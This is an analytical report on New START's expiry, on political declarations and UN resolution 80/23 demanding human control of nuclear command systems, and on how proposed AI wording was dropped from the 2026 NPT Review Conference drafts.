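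Several of the treaty's rules support this argument. The treaty let mobile missiles move freely in the field because, according to the State Department's analysis, they are hard to destroy there and therefore stabilizing. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, which favoured weapons that take hours to arrive over missiles that take minutes. The warhead limit may also have helped. The Federation of American Scientists believes that Russia reduced the number of warheads on several types of ICBM to stay within it. An attacker has to use at least one warhead to destroy a silo missile, so a missile carrying three or more is a better target than one carrying a single warhead, and its owner has more reason to launch it before it is hit.

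The inspections and data also gave officers a picture of the other side's normal behaviour. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told the Council on Foreign Relations that both countries had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". Knowing more about the other side's forces could help an officer judge whether an alarm is false. Stanislav Petrov, for example, doubted the five missiles on his screen in 1983 because he had an idea of what a real American attack would look like.

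Article X of New START prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without this ban, analysts may suspect an attack if an early-warning satellite stops working, at a time when both countries are digitizing nuclear command. This is the strongest link between the treaty and NC3, though it is somewhat indirect, because the ban protected systems that a state used to verify the treaty. A satellite that detects missile launches can also observe tests, so it arguably qualified, but the text does not name warning systems. The 1971 agreement still requires notice if something interferes with warning systems, which is weaker than a ban on interference.

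The treaty's limits and inspections probably did little to reduce the pressure to automate. The treaty did not lengthen a missile's flight or require either side to lower its readiness. A president would still have had less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, and 1,550 warheads are more than enough to destroy a capital and its command posts. Both countries modernized their command systems while the treaty was in force. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian forces, doubts that the total mattered much to Moscow. He told Russia Matters that Russia would not worry too much whether the United States had 1,550 warheads "or, say, 3550".

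The people who worked on the treaty also tend to predict other consequences from its loss. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, expects less precise intelligence estimates and commanders who ask for "more stuff", meaning weapons and budgets. The Federation of American Scientists comes closer to automation, listing "cyber and AI capabilities" among the areas in which both countries are likely to invest more, although it does not mention nuclear command there. The treaty's indirect benefit is plausible and is a good reason to want inspections back, but it cannot replace a rule on automation, because a government could have all the reassurance the treaty offered and still automate its launch system.

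### Suspension and expiry

Most of these benefits had disappeared well before the treaty expired. The two countries agreed to halt inspections and meetings of the commission during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never restarted. New START was due to end in February 2021. Russia rejected President Trump's proposal for a short extension tied to new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Two days before the deadline, Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years, the only extension its text allowed.

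In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart inspections, and Russia refused. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* reports that Russia promised to keep to the central limits but stopped providing data and taking part in the commission. The United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful". Article XIV let a party withdraw on three months' notice, but did not let it suspend some of its obligations while staying in the treaty. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

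From then on, neither side could verify the number of warheads on the other's missiles. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this assessment came from national technical means. In the worked example, one extra warhead is a breach, but without inspectors American intelligence could not establish whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

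On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired, if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied. In January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement." New START expired on 5 February, leaving both countries' strategic forces without treaty limits for the first time since the early 1970s.

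On the same day, Trump called on social media for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States had two priorities. It wanted to account for all Russian nuclear weapons, including novel ones and the tactical weapons that New START left out, and to address the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Such a treaty might well cover Poseidon. Neither priority, as Liang reports them, concerns command systems, so "modernized" seems to refer to more countries and more kinds of weapon.

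During talks in Abu Dhabi, American and Russian representatives also reportedly discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) dates this pledge, which is only a political commitment, to 12 February.

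### Force levels since the expiry

Public evidence about force levels since February 2026 is thin. Liang's account from March does not report that either country had gone above the old limits. DiNanno mentioned that the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many weapons each side could add to its existing missiles and bombers:

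| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 more warheads, including missiles in 50 empty silos | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more is realistic; 800 to 900 is the theoretical maximum | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds of weapons |

Bombers would be the quickest to load, in days or weeks. New START's counting rule already allowed this, so the treaty's expiry doesn't change whether it is legal. Submarines would take many months because each has to return to port, and refilling the empty American silos would probably take several years. Congress has already provided $62 million to reopen the four missile tubes that the Navy closed on each submarine to comply with the treaty. Work could begin as early as March 2026.

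Neither country is likely to load its full capacity of warheads. Doing so would use money and staff they need for new weapons, and war planners do not want submarine crews to have to fire eight warheads when a president asks for one or two. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours a modest US increase to cover the growing number of targets in China. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, asks why anyone would expect Russia and China not to respond with their own increases.

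Lavrov's condition will be difficult to apply. Russia has promised to stay within the limits as long as the United States does, but it can no longer inspect American missiles or receive data on them. It can count silos and submarines by satellite, but it has to estimate how many warheads the missiles carry.

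## Declarations of human control and the 2025 General Assembly resolution

Neither New START nor any of the older treaties requires that a nuclear launch be ordered by a person. Since 2022, governments have addressed this through political commitments, which are public promises that are not binding under international law. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states have promised to keep some form of human control. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over all nuclear command systems, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution.

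### What governments have promised

The United States, the United Kingdom and France have made the widest promise. In a 2022 paper to the NPT parties, they undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN for all three countries, repeats these words and calls the commitment long-standing. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

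That September, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for a summit on military AI and adopted a "Blueprint for Action". It calls for human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Its wording closely follows the three-power paper. China attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The headline of Fortune's agency report, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates the case, since the blueprint is not legally binding and sets no penalty for ignoring it.

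On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, China had declined a longer formula in the blueprint, which also referred to informing and executing decisions. It is unclear whether China objected to that wording, because the Chinese embassy in Seoul gave no explanation when reporters asked, and the blueprint covered much else about military AI that China might have disliked.

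The US Congress put a related policy statement into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. Under it, AI should not compromise safeguards such as the validation of orders or the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. Only Congress can repeal this policy, so a new president cannot drop it as easily as a diplomatic statement. But "should not" is mild wording, and the provision leaves the government to judge what would compromise a safeguard.

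In 2025, the General Assembly took note of existing promises of human control by China and the United States, then France and the United Kingdom, and urged "other similar explicit declarations". Russia was the only NPT nuclear-weapon state it did not name, and other governments have no agreed Russian wording to hold Moscow to. This does not prove that Russia rejects human control. On the best available evidence, even Perimeter had an officer at the end of the chain.

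A public promise can occasionally become a legal duty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, because it had spoken publicly and with the intention of being bound. The statements on human control are less likely to be binding. The three powers present theirs as a continuation of their own policy, and Biden and Xi affirmed a "need". The French promise was also definite enough for anyone with the right instruments to check, whereas nobody outside a command post can tell whether a person there is "involved".

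### How far each promise reaches

The US-China formula covers one moment, the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three-power formula covers the steps before it, in which people and machines inform the leader, and the steps after it, in which they carry out the order. The American statute mainly concerns the later steps. Applied to the launch sequence, the differences look like this:

| Step | US-China, 2024 | Three powers, 2022 | US statute |
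|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missiles | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Not mentioned |
| Judging whether the attack is real | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Drafting and ranking strike options | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Not mentioned |
| The leader's choice | Covered | Assumed | Assumed |
| Authenticating and sending the order | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Turning the launch keys | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

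Suppose software generates a warning that 200 missiles are on their way, no officer checks it, and a president orders a launch. He has kept the US-China promise, because a human made the decision, but broken the three-power promise, because no human controlled an action critical to informing him. The result is similar if he decides carefully but a program then authenticates his order and fires the missiles without crews, because no human takes part in executing the decision.

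A system like Perimeter is a harder case for the US-China formula. In a hypothetical version with no duty officer, a leader would grant permission in advance, and the rockets would launch if the sensors registered explosions and communications failed. The government could say that the leader made the decision when he gave permission. The better answer is that he decided only what would happen under certain conditions, because if he had already decided to use nuclear weapons, the launch would not depend on the sensors. But the wording also allows the government's reading, which a state that wanted to keep such a system would surely adopt.

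Nobody can apply the three-power formula literally. An infrared satellite detects a rocket engine without human help, and that detection is critical to informing a president. A ballistic missile also flies to its target without human help. The formula must therefore mean that people take part at each important stage, while machines may perform many of the actions within it. The three governments are left to decide which actions are "critical" and how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's assessment is involved, though Kimball's point about automation bias suggests that he may add very little.

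Still, the three-power promise is much more useful than the US-China one. It gives critics grounds to object if the Pentagon removes the early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM, or if software starts to deliver threat assessments straight to the president. The US-China promise covers neither change, and is valuable mainly because China made it.

### Whether the present US administration has confirmed them

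The Biden administration made both diplomatic promises, and the Trump administration has confirmed the one made jointly with Britain and France. France delivered the joint statement on 31 October 2025 on behalf of all three countries, using the words "our three countries reiterate". Three days later, the American delegate referred the committee to the statement, calling it a joint explanation with the British and French allies, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

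The joint statement does not mention the US-China affirmation. The omission makes little practical difference, because a government that keeps people in control of informing and executing a decision presumably also has a person making it. But Biden made his promise together with China's president, and a statement with two allies does not replace repeating it to Beijing. The confirmation is also rather weak. It is a single sentence in a speech that covers half a dozen other votes, and it explains why the three governments had just opposed a resolution on human control.

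### The text of resolution 80/23

Mexico led the work on that resolution and began consultations in July 2025. The catalogue entry for the draft, United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is dated 16 October and lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records that when Mexico presented the draft on 30 October, it assured delegates that the text would cost nothing and set up no new process or mechanism. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reports that more delegations than ever were worried in 2025 about AI in nuclear command, and quotes Mozambique's warning that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

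The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the preamble, the Assembly gives two main reasons for concern. AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control and leave less time to act, especially in launch decisions. AI systems also have technical weaknesses, including "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible). The Assembly fears that either could lead to the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized" use of nuclear weapons. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement uses only the words "accidental or unauthorized". "Unintended" seems to cover a launch that a leader orders because of a false assessment, which fits the 1971 wording less easily.

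Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses. It argued that malfunctions and intrusions are general digital risks and that the wording implied an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The false missile counts of June 1980 support the first objection, since they came from a faulty chip and did not involve AI. The second objection holds as long as someone checks an AI system's output before acting on it, and the resolution is meant to secure that check.

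In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of the systems for nuclear command, control and communications until states have eliminated the weapons, and adds "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". Despite the resolution's title, the word "including" means that the demand covers automation in general, not only AI. It applies to a launch system that follows fixed rules from the 1980s as well as to a new one that uses machine learning.

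Paragraph 1 also names no state, so it applies to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as well as to the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. It covers the whole command system, whereas the US-China formula covers one decision. Its weakness is that "control" and "oversight" are undefined. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how states have discussed human control over autonomous conventional weapons for more than a decade and still disagreed in 2025 on whether the law requires it. The resolution also does not mention early warning by name. Most accounts of NC3 include the sensors, but a government that wanted a narrow reading could claim that a radar is not part of "command, control and communications".

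In **paragraph 2**, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish national policies on AI in command systems. Under these policies, systems that integrate AI should remain subject to human control and oversight and should not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This paragraph is narrower than paragraph 1 because it applies only to systems with AI and, if "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning, only to five governments.

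The phrase about initiating decisions is awkward because an early-warning computer that reports an attack sets off the emergency conference and, in that sense, initiates a decision. The Assembly presumably meant that a machine must not decide by itself, since otherwise paragraph 2 would prohibit automated warning.

The resolution also asks states to go beyond affirming human control and "operationalize" it, which would mean setting out who checks an assessment, who can reject it and what happens if the software fails. The three-power statement does none of this. But paragraph 2 asks states to share such measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can publish one sentence and claim that the rest is secret. The Assembly set no deadline or format for the policies and chose no body to receive them.

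Paragraph 3 of the resolution bears most directly on the treaties. In it, the Assembly stresses the urgent need to develop "common understandings" and confidence-building measures on human control, and lists "meetings of parties to relevant treaties" among the places to do so. The obvious meeting was the 2026 NPT Review Conference, where an agreed reading of "control" in Article I would have carried legal weight, but the conference adopted no language on AI. New START's consultative commission would have been another suitable place, but it was no longer meeting, and the treaty expired two months after the Assembly's vote.

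**Paragraph 4** puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

Resolution 80/23 uses the verb "demands", but the General Assembly can only make recommendations on security matters. A state does not break international law by ignoring the resolution.

### The two votes

The Assembly's members voted on the text twice, once in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, and then in plenary. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The committee vote must have taken place on 31 October, because Mexico had announced it for that morning and France explained its vote later that day, although *U.S., Russia Oppose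 UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates it to 6 November.

The plenary adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that the additional opponent was the Central African Republic. Of the 193 members, 22 did not take part. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the text, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

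### Why states that had promised human control did not vote for it

In explaining their votes against the resolution, the United States, Britain and France said it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. The objection has some merit, because the opportunities mentioned in the preamble concern disarmament, such as using AI to help verify that a state has given up its weapons. The Assembly did not acknowledge that better software might catch a false alarm.

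This reason seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other governments shared it and voted differently. Switzerland said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but voted yes. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. Governments also do not usually vote against a principle they have endorsed for years because of an omission from a preamble.

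Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, offer another explanation. They think the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is an inference, but the joint statement gives it some support. In the same speech, the three powers insisted that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they have not joined, neither reflects nor contributes to customary international law. They may well have worried that a yes vote on the resolution would also help to turn their own policy into a rule that 190 other states could interpret, whereas they can decide for themselves which actions are critical under a promise they wrote.

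Some accounts say the United States also objected that the UN was moving towards "a global governance regime" for AI. The United States said this about a separate resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. Klare finds its vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with the same outlook, which is plausible. That outlook cannot explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed or abstained on the general resolution.

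According to Mennesson and Harjani, Russia objected to the forum, arguing that the General Assembly should not take up the subject before the five nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Those states know far more about their command systems than anyone else, and a rule they had not accepted would have no effect. But by May 2026 they had not agreed even on launch notices, and waiting for them would in practice let any one of them stop other countries, including those that fallout would reach, from discussing the danger.

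Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states but give no details. China's abstention is fairly easy to reconcile with its promise of November 2024, because it had accepted human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while paragraph 1 covers the entire command system. The American, British and French votes are harder to reconcile with those countries' promises, because the three-power formula already covers warning, advice and the transmission of orders.

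Pakistan abstained for nearly the opposite reason. It argued that the resolution left out risks from AI beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear powers manage these systems and how much they disclose about them. The second point would matter in any negotiation, because a state that publishes little would have to reveal more new information than the United States would to meet the same request for doctrine. Mennesson and Harjani report no reason for India's abstention.

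Mexico had tried to win these states over. Switzerland praised it for focusing and balancing the text during the consultations, but Egypt complained that the draft had lost much of its ambition and regretted that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Egypt also disliked the word "possible" in the title because it considers the risks real. The concessions may have helped with countries such as Switzerland, but no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

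Supporters worried that by demanding human control of nuclear weapons, the Assembly might seem to accept the weapons under that condition. Zimbabwe (2025) therefore explained that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which appears in each of the resolution's first three paragraphs, addresses the same concern.

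### The follow-up in 2026

Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution's main achievement was putting the subject on the UN's agenda, where common rules might develop gradually. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis, is more reserved, calling the text a cautious move towards risk reduction that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit. The voting record better supports the reserved view. States without nuclear weapons can agree on a definition of human control, but they cannot show that any command post meets it.

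Paragraph 4 put the item back on the First Committee's agenda in October 2026. An agenda item lets states propose a new resolution but does not require one, and it is unclear whether the committee adopted a second text on nuclear command. Its other work showed little sign that the nuclear powers were moving closer together. According to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), a Jiji Press report, the committee passed Japan's annual disarmament resolution with 150 votes in favour. China and Russia were among the seven opponents, and the United States and France abstained.

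A clearer statement came from the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which closed in New York on 4 December 2026. The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it. In their declaration, the 75 parties warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could raise nuclear risks, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

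The declaration improves on resolution 80/23 in one respect, because it mentions early warning and so rules out the argument that sensors fall outside the command system. It is politically weaker because none of the states that adopted it has nuclear weapons, and so none has a nuclear command system to keep under human control. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the conference had nevertheless influenced the nuclear powers. Her examples were a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law on compensation for test victims, neither of which concerns how a state would launch its weapons.

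The prohibition treaty may affect automation more through its restrictions on suppliers. Article 1 forbids parties to assist "anyone", in any way, with a prohibited activity, which includes possessing or using nuclear weapons. Article 5 requires each party to prevent such activities by people under its jurisdiction. Under the NPT, a firm in a non-nuclear-weapon state may write launch software for a nuclear power. If the firm is in Ireland or Austria, both parties to the prohibition treaty, its government would have a strong case for stopping it. The case would be less certain for warning software, which a government might defend as a way to prevent a mistaken launch, or for a general-purpose AI model that a foreign military later adapted without telling the developer.

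## The 2026 NPT Review Conference: text on AI proposed and dropped

The NPT parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly voted on human control in resolution 80/23. All five nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty, so any wording the conference adopted by consensus would have had the support of all five, which the resolution lacked. The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, included a call for human control of nuclear weapons in his first draft of the final document. He removed it about two weeks later, apparently because Russia objected, and the conference then failed for a different reason.

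### From the preparatory meetings to New York

The United States, Britain and France had presented their promise of human control to the NPT parties in 2022. That year's conference adopted no substantive document because Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

AI came up again at the 2024 preparatory meeting. According to the chair's summary published by the NPT Preparatory Committee, some states wanted discussions of nuclear deterrence to focus more on its risks, including "the unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies". Neither this passage nor the passage supporting work on AI mentions who should make a launch decision. The 2025 preparatory meeting ended without any recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations or a decision*, so Viet had no agreed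 text to start from.

Governments also submit working papers proposing wording for the final document. Twelve states, including Germany, Japan, Mexico and Türkiye, submitted the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), which lists eleven ways to reduce nuclear risks. The closest to NC3 is to minimize "vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", which fits a hacked warning computer better than a program that replaces an officer. The states also asked for lower operational readiness and for the prevention of unintended or accidental use. The list does not mention AI or human control, although Mexico had just led the work on resolution 80/23. The twelve states say they took most of their recommendations from older papers, which may explain the omission.

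Other delegations were more direct. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, name the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of human control over NC3. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

### Five drafts in sixteen days

Viet circulated a "zero draft" on 6 May and four revisions by 22 May. The most detailed source for their wording is an anonymous comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), on the website of the chatbot Claude, which labels it unverified. It matches more reliable sources where they overlap. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) quotes other paragraphs of the 6 May draft with the same numbers and almost the same words. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) quotes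 the same phrase on human control from the 17 May draft. The comparison is the only source for the AI wording of 13 May.

| Draft | Human control | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May, paragraph 61 | "human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures against the risks of emerging technologies, including interference in command and control; AI not named |
| 13 May, paragraph 60 | Human control and involvement "over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | As before, but with AI named |
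| 17 May, paragraph 59 | "Full and effective" human control and involvement over the same decisions | AI still named; benefits of technology added; command and control removed |
| 21 May | None | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| 22 May | None | The same discussions |

All three versions of the paragraph were in the part of the draft about Article VI. Viet was therefore treating human control as a step related to disarmament, not proposing a definition of the word "control" in Article I.

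The 6 May draft was the broadest, because human control "over nuclear weapons" could include how a state stores, moves and readies them, as well as the decision to use them. Many states supported this line, but several said the draft had too little on AI in nuclear command. Several also wanted to require nuclear-weapon states to always keep effective human control over decisions on use. On 13 May Viet replaced the broader phrase with wording that named AI and referred to those decisions. He also added wording that welcomed the statements nuclear-weapon states had already made. The new text was close to what the United States and China had affirmed in 2024, and included the word "involvement" from the three-power promise.

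According to the second part of the comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), on 17 May the paragraph lost its reference to interference in command and control and gained a call to make the most of new technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. This may have been a response to the three Western powers' objection to resolution 80/23.

The human-control wording was gone by 21 May. Elbahtimy found that only the reference to discussions on emerging technologies remained, in a list of possible topics for reducing risks. On 17 May, Viet had urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures such as the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and, according to the comparison, procedures that would give leaders more time to decide. In the 21 May draft, he asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". This change may be as serious as the loss of the AI paragraph, because lower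 alert levels and more time to decide would both have reduced the pressure to automate.

### Was Russia the only objector?

In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Tariq Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, writes that Russia "alone had opposed" language on AI in nuclear command and that the final version of the document dropped it. His timing is doubtful, since Elbahtimy found the human-control text missing from the previous day's draft. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) describe two other paragraphs, one on North Korea and one on Zaporizhzhia, that Viet cut in the last round, apparently because of Russian objections.

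Sethi and Samudra agree with Rauf that Russia objected, but the other evidence does not settle whether it was the only state to do so. The drafts do not record who asked for changes. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a press account, confirms that the text was in the first draft and not in the last, but does not identify who objected. The Arms Control Association reported only support and requests for stronger wording in the second week. It expected the United States, Russia and China to respond in more detail to the disarmament passages in the third week.

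The evidence that Russia objected is therefore fairly good, but the claim that no other nuclear-weapon state did so comes from one author. That claim is plausible, because by 13 May the paragraph added little to what the other four had already promised. However, a state that disliked the text could have kept quiet and let Russia take the blame. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five worked together to remove commitments to specific steps that would reduce the number and role of their weapons, although they do not list the AI paragraph among the commitments removed.

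The only recorded reason for Russia's objection is that it considered the reference unnecessary. Russia may have thought human control too obvious to mention, or it may still have wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss the subject among themselves first, as it had argued in 2025. Neither explanation is very satisfying, because a government that already keeps humans in control gives up little by agreeing to say so. Rauf adds that Russia insisted on language "so hedged as to be meaningless", which suggests that it bargained over the wording before Viet dropped the reference.

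Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states in general want to keep the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but the evidence for the others is thin. None of these accounts gives an American, British, French or Chinese reason for opposing the paragraph, or shows those governments defending it. On 21 May the three Western powers issued a joint statement calling for "concrete risk reduction measures", but the parts that Flatoff and Kimball quote deal with strategic stability talks and nuclear testing, not AI. The American delegate later said that his country had been prepared to accept the last draft, which shows only that the United States was willing to accept a text without the paragraph.

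### How one objection can remove a paragraph

Consensus means that no state formally objects. The parties accept or reject the final document as a whole, so a state that dislikes one paragraph can threaten to block all of it.

About 130 states attended. Suppose 129 of them want a paragraph on human control and one says it will reject any document that contains it. If the president keeps the paragraph, the conference fails. If he removes it, the 129 still get the rest, and few of them would reject a document on disarmament, safeguards and nuclear energy because one paragraph is missing. He therefore has a strong reason to remove the paragraph, and when he does the same for each objection, the document shrinks to what every state will tolerate. Viet, the president, told the closing meeting, "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy." His first draft was 13 pages long and his last was eight.

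The procedure also made it easy to object privately. When Viet presented the 21 May draft, he said the plenary would not go through it paragraph by paragraph and asked delegations not to reopen the text. He was still willing to meet them privately. So no state had to explain to the whole conference why the draft should not mention human control.

A single objection does not always succeed, however. The United States called several elements of the text on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty "problematic" and tried to remove the text's support for the treaty. Most states insisted on keeping it, and the final draft still included the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify. The support may have survived because 178 states had ratified the treaty and had defended it at NPT meetings for decades. Human control was a newer cause, and its supporters seem not to have made it a condition of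 their agreement.

Deciding by consensus was also partly a choice, since the draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. If all 130 participants had voted, 87 votes would have been enough. But a vote could not have secured Russia's agreement, which was the main thing the General Assembly had been unable to get.

### Why the conference failed

The AI paragraph was already out of the draft when the conference failed, so it did not cause the failure. The main dispute on the last day was over paragraph 15, which stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on this language. Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

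Viet announced that evening that there was no consensus and did not put the document to a decision. He called paragraph 15 "a very important reason" but said other sections had caused difficulties too. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) likewise treats the dispute between the United States and Iran as only part of the explanation, since many delegations criticized the final text in their closing remarks. The American delegate blamed Iran alone. None of these accounts names AI as a reason for the collapse.

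The supporters of human control gave up their paragraph and got nothing in return, because the document failed anyway. Keeping the paragraph would not have saved the document, and might have given Russia a reason to block it as well.

### What the paragraph would have changed

Adopting the 17 May wording would have changed Russia's position most. Russia would have joined a call for human control and involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and other governments could have cited the text it had agreed to. The commitment would still have been political, and "calls for" is milder than the "demands" of resolution 80/23, but all five nuclear-weapon states would have accepted it.

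The dropped paragraph would also have helped the case against a fully automatic version of Perimeter. It called for human control "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with a system that launches hours after a leader gave permission. The US-China formula leaves room to argue that the advance permission was itself the decision, and the NPT text would have weakened that argument.

The proposed wording would have done much less about warning and decision support, because it covered only the decision and did not specify how much "involvement" it required. The United States, Britain and France might have been tempted to treat it as the new standard in place of their own broader promise. Critics could have responded by pointing to the sentence welcoming the three countries' earlier statements.

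The parties would also have committed to "transparent and evidence-based discussions" aimed at agreeing on measures against the risks. This could have given the next preparatory meeting, in 2028, something to work on. The paragraph did not include inspections or require any state to describe its command system.

The sentence that remained in the last draft would have changed almost nothing, because nuclear-weapon states could still have discussed emerging technologies without mentioning launch orders, or not discussed those technologies at all.

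### Whether the NPT is the right forum

According to a meeting summary on the website Citizen Portal, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that discussions on AI in nuclear command were under way in Geneva and other forums, and that the NPT review might not address military AI directly. She was describing the diplomatic schedule more than arguing that AI should be kept out of the NPT.

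There are also arguments for using another forum. A general discussion of military AI can bring in technical experts and deal with conventional weapons, which share many sensors and networks with NC3. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a permanent negotiating body, includes all nine nuclear-armed states, whereas a rule agreed under the NPT would leave out India and Pakistan, rivals whose missiles can reach each other within minutes. But the Conference works by consensus, as the NPT review conference does, so a single member can block a negotiation. The twelve states of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative complained in their paper about the Conference's continued lack of progress on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

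The five nuclear-weapon states were already together at the NPT conference, under a treaty that obliges them to negotiate on disarmament, and in 2010 they had accepted that preventing accidental use was part of that work. Russia's view that the five should talk first is no reason to avoid the NPT, since they could have met on the margins of the conference and brought their answer back to it. They evidently managed to work together in New York to remove commitments from the draft. The NPT is a sensible place for a first agreement among the five, even if a later rule has to be negotiated elsewhere to include the other four nuclear-armed states.

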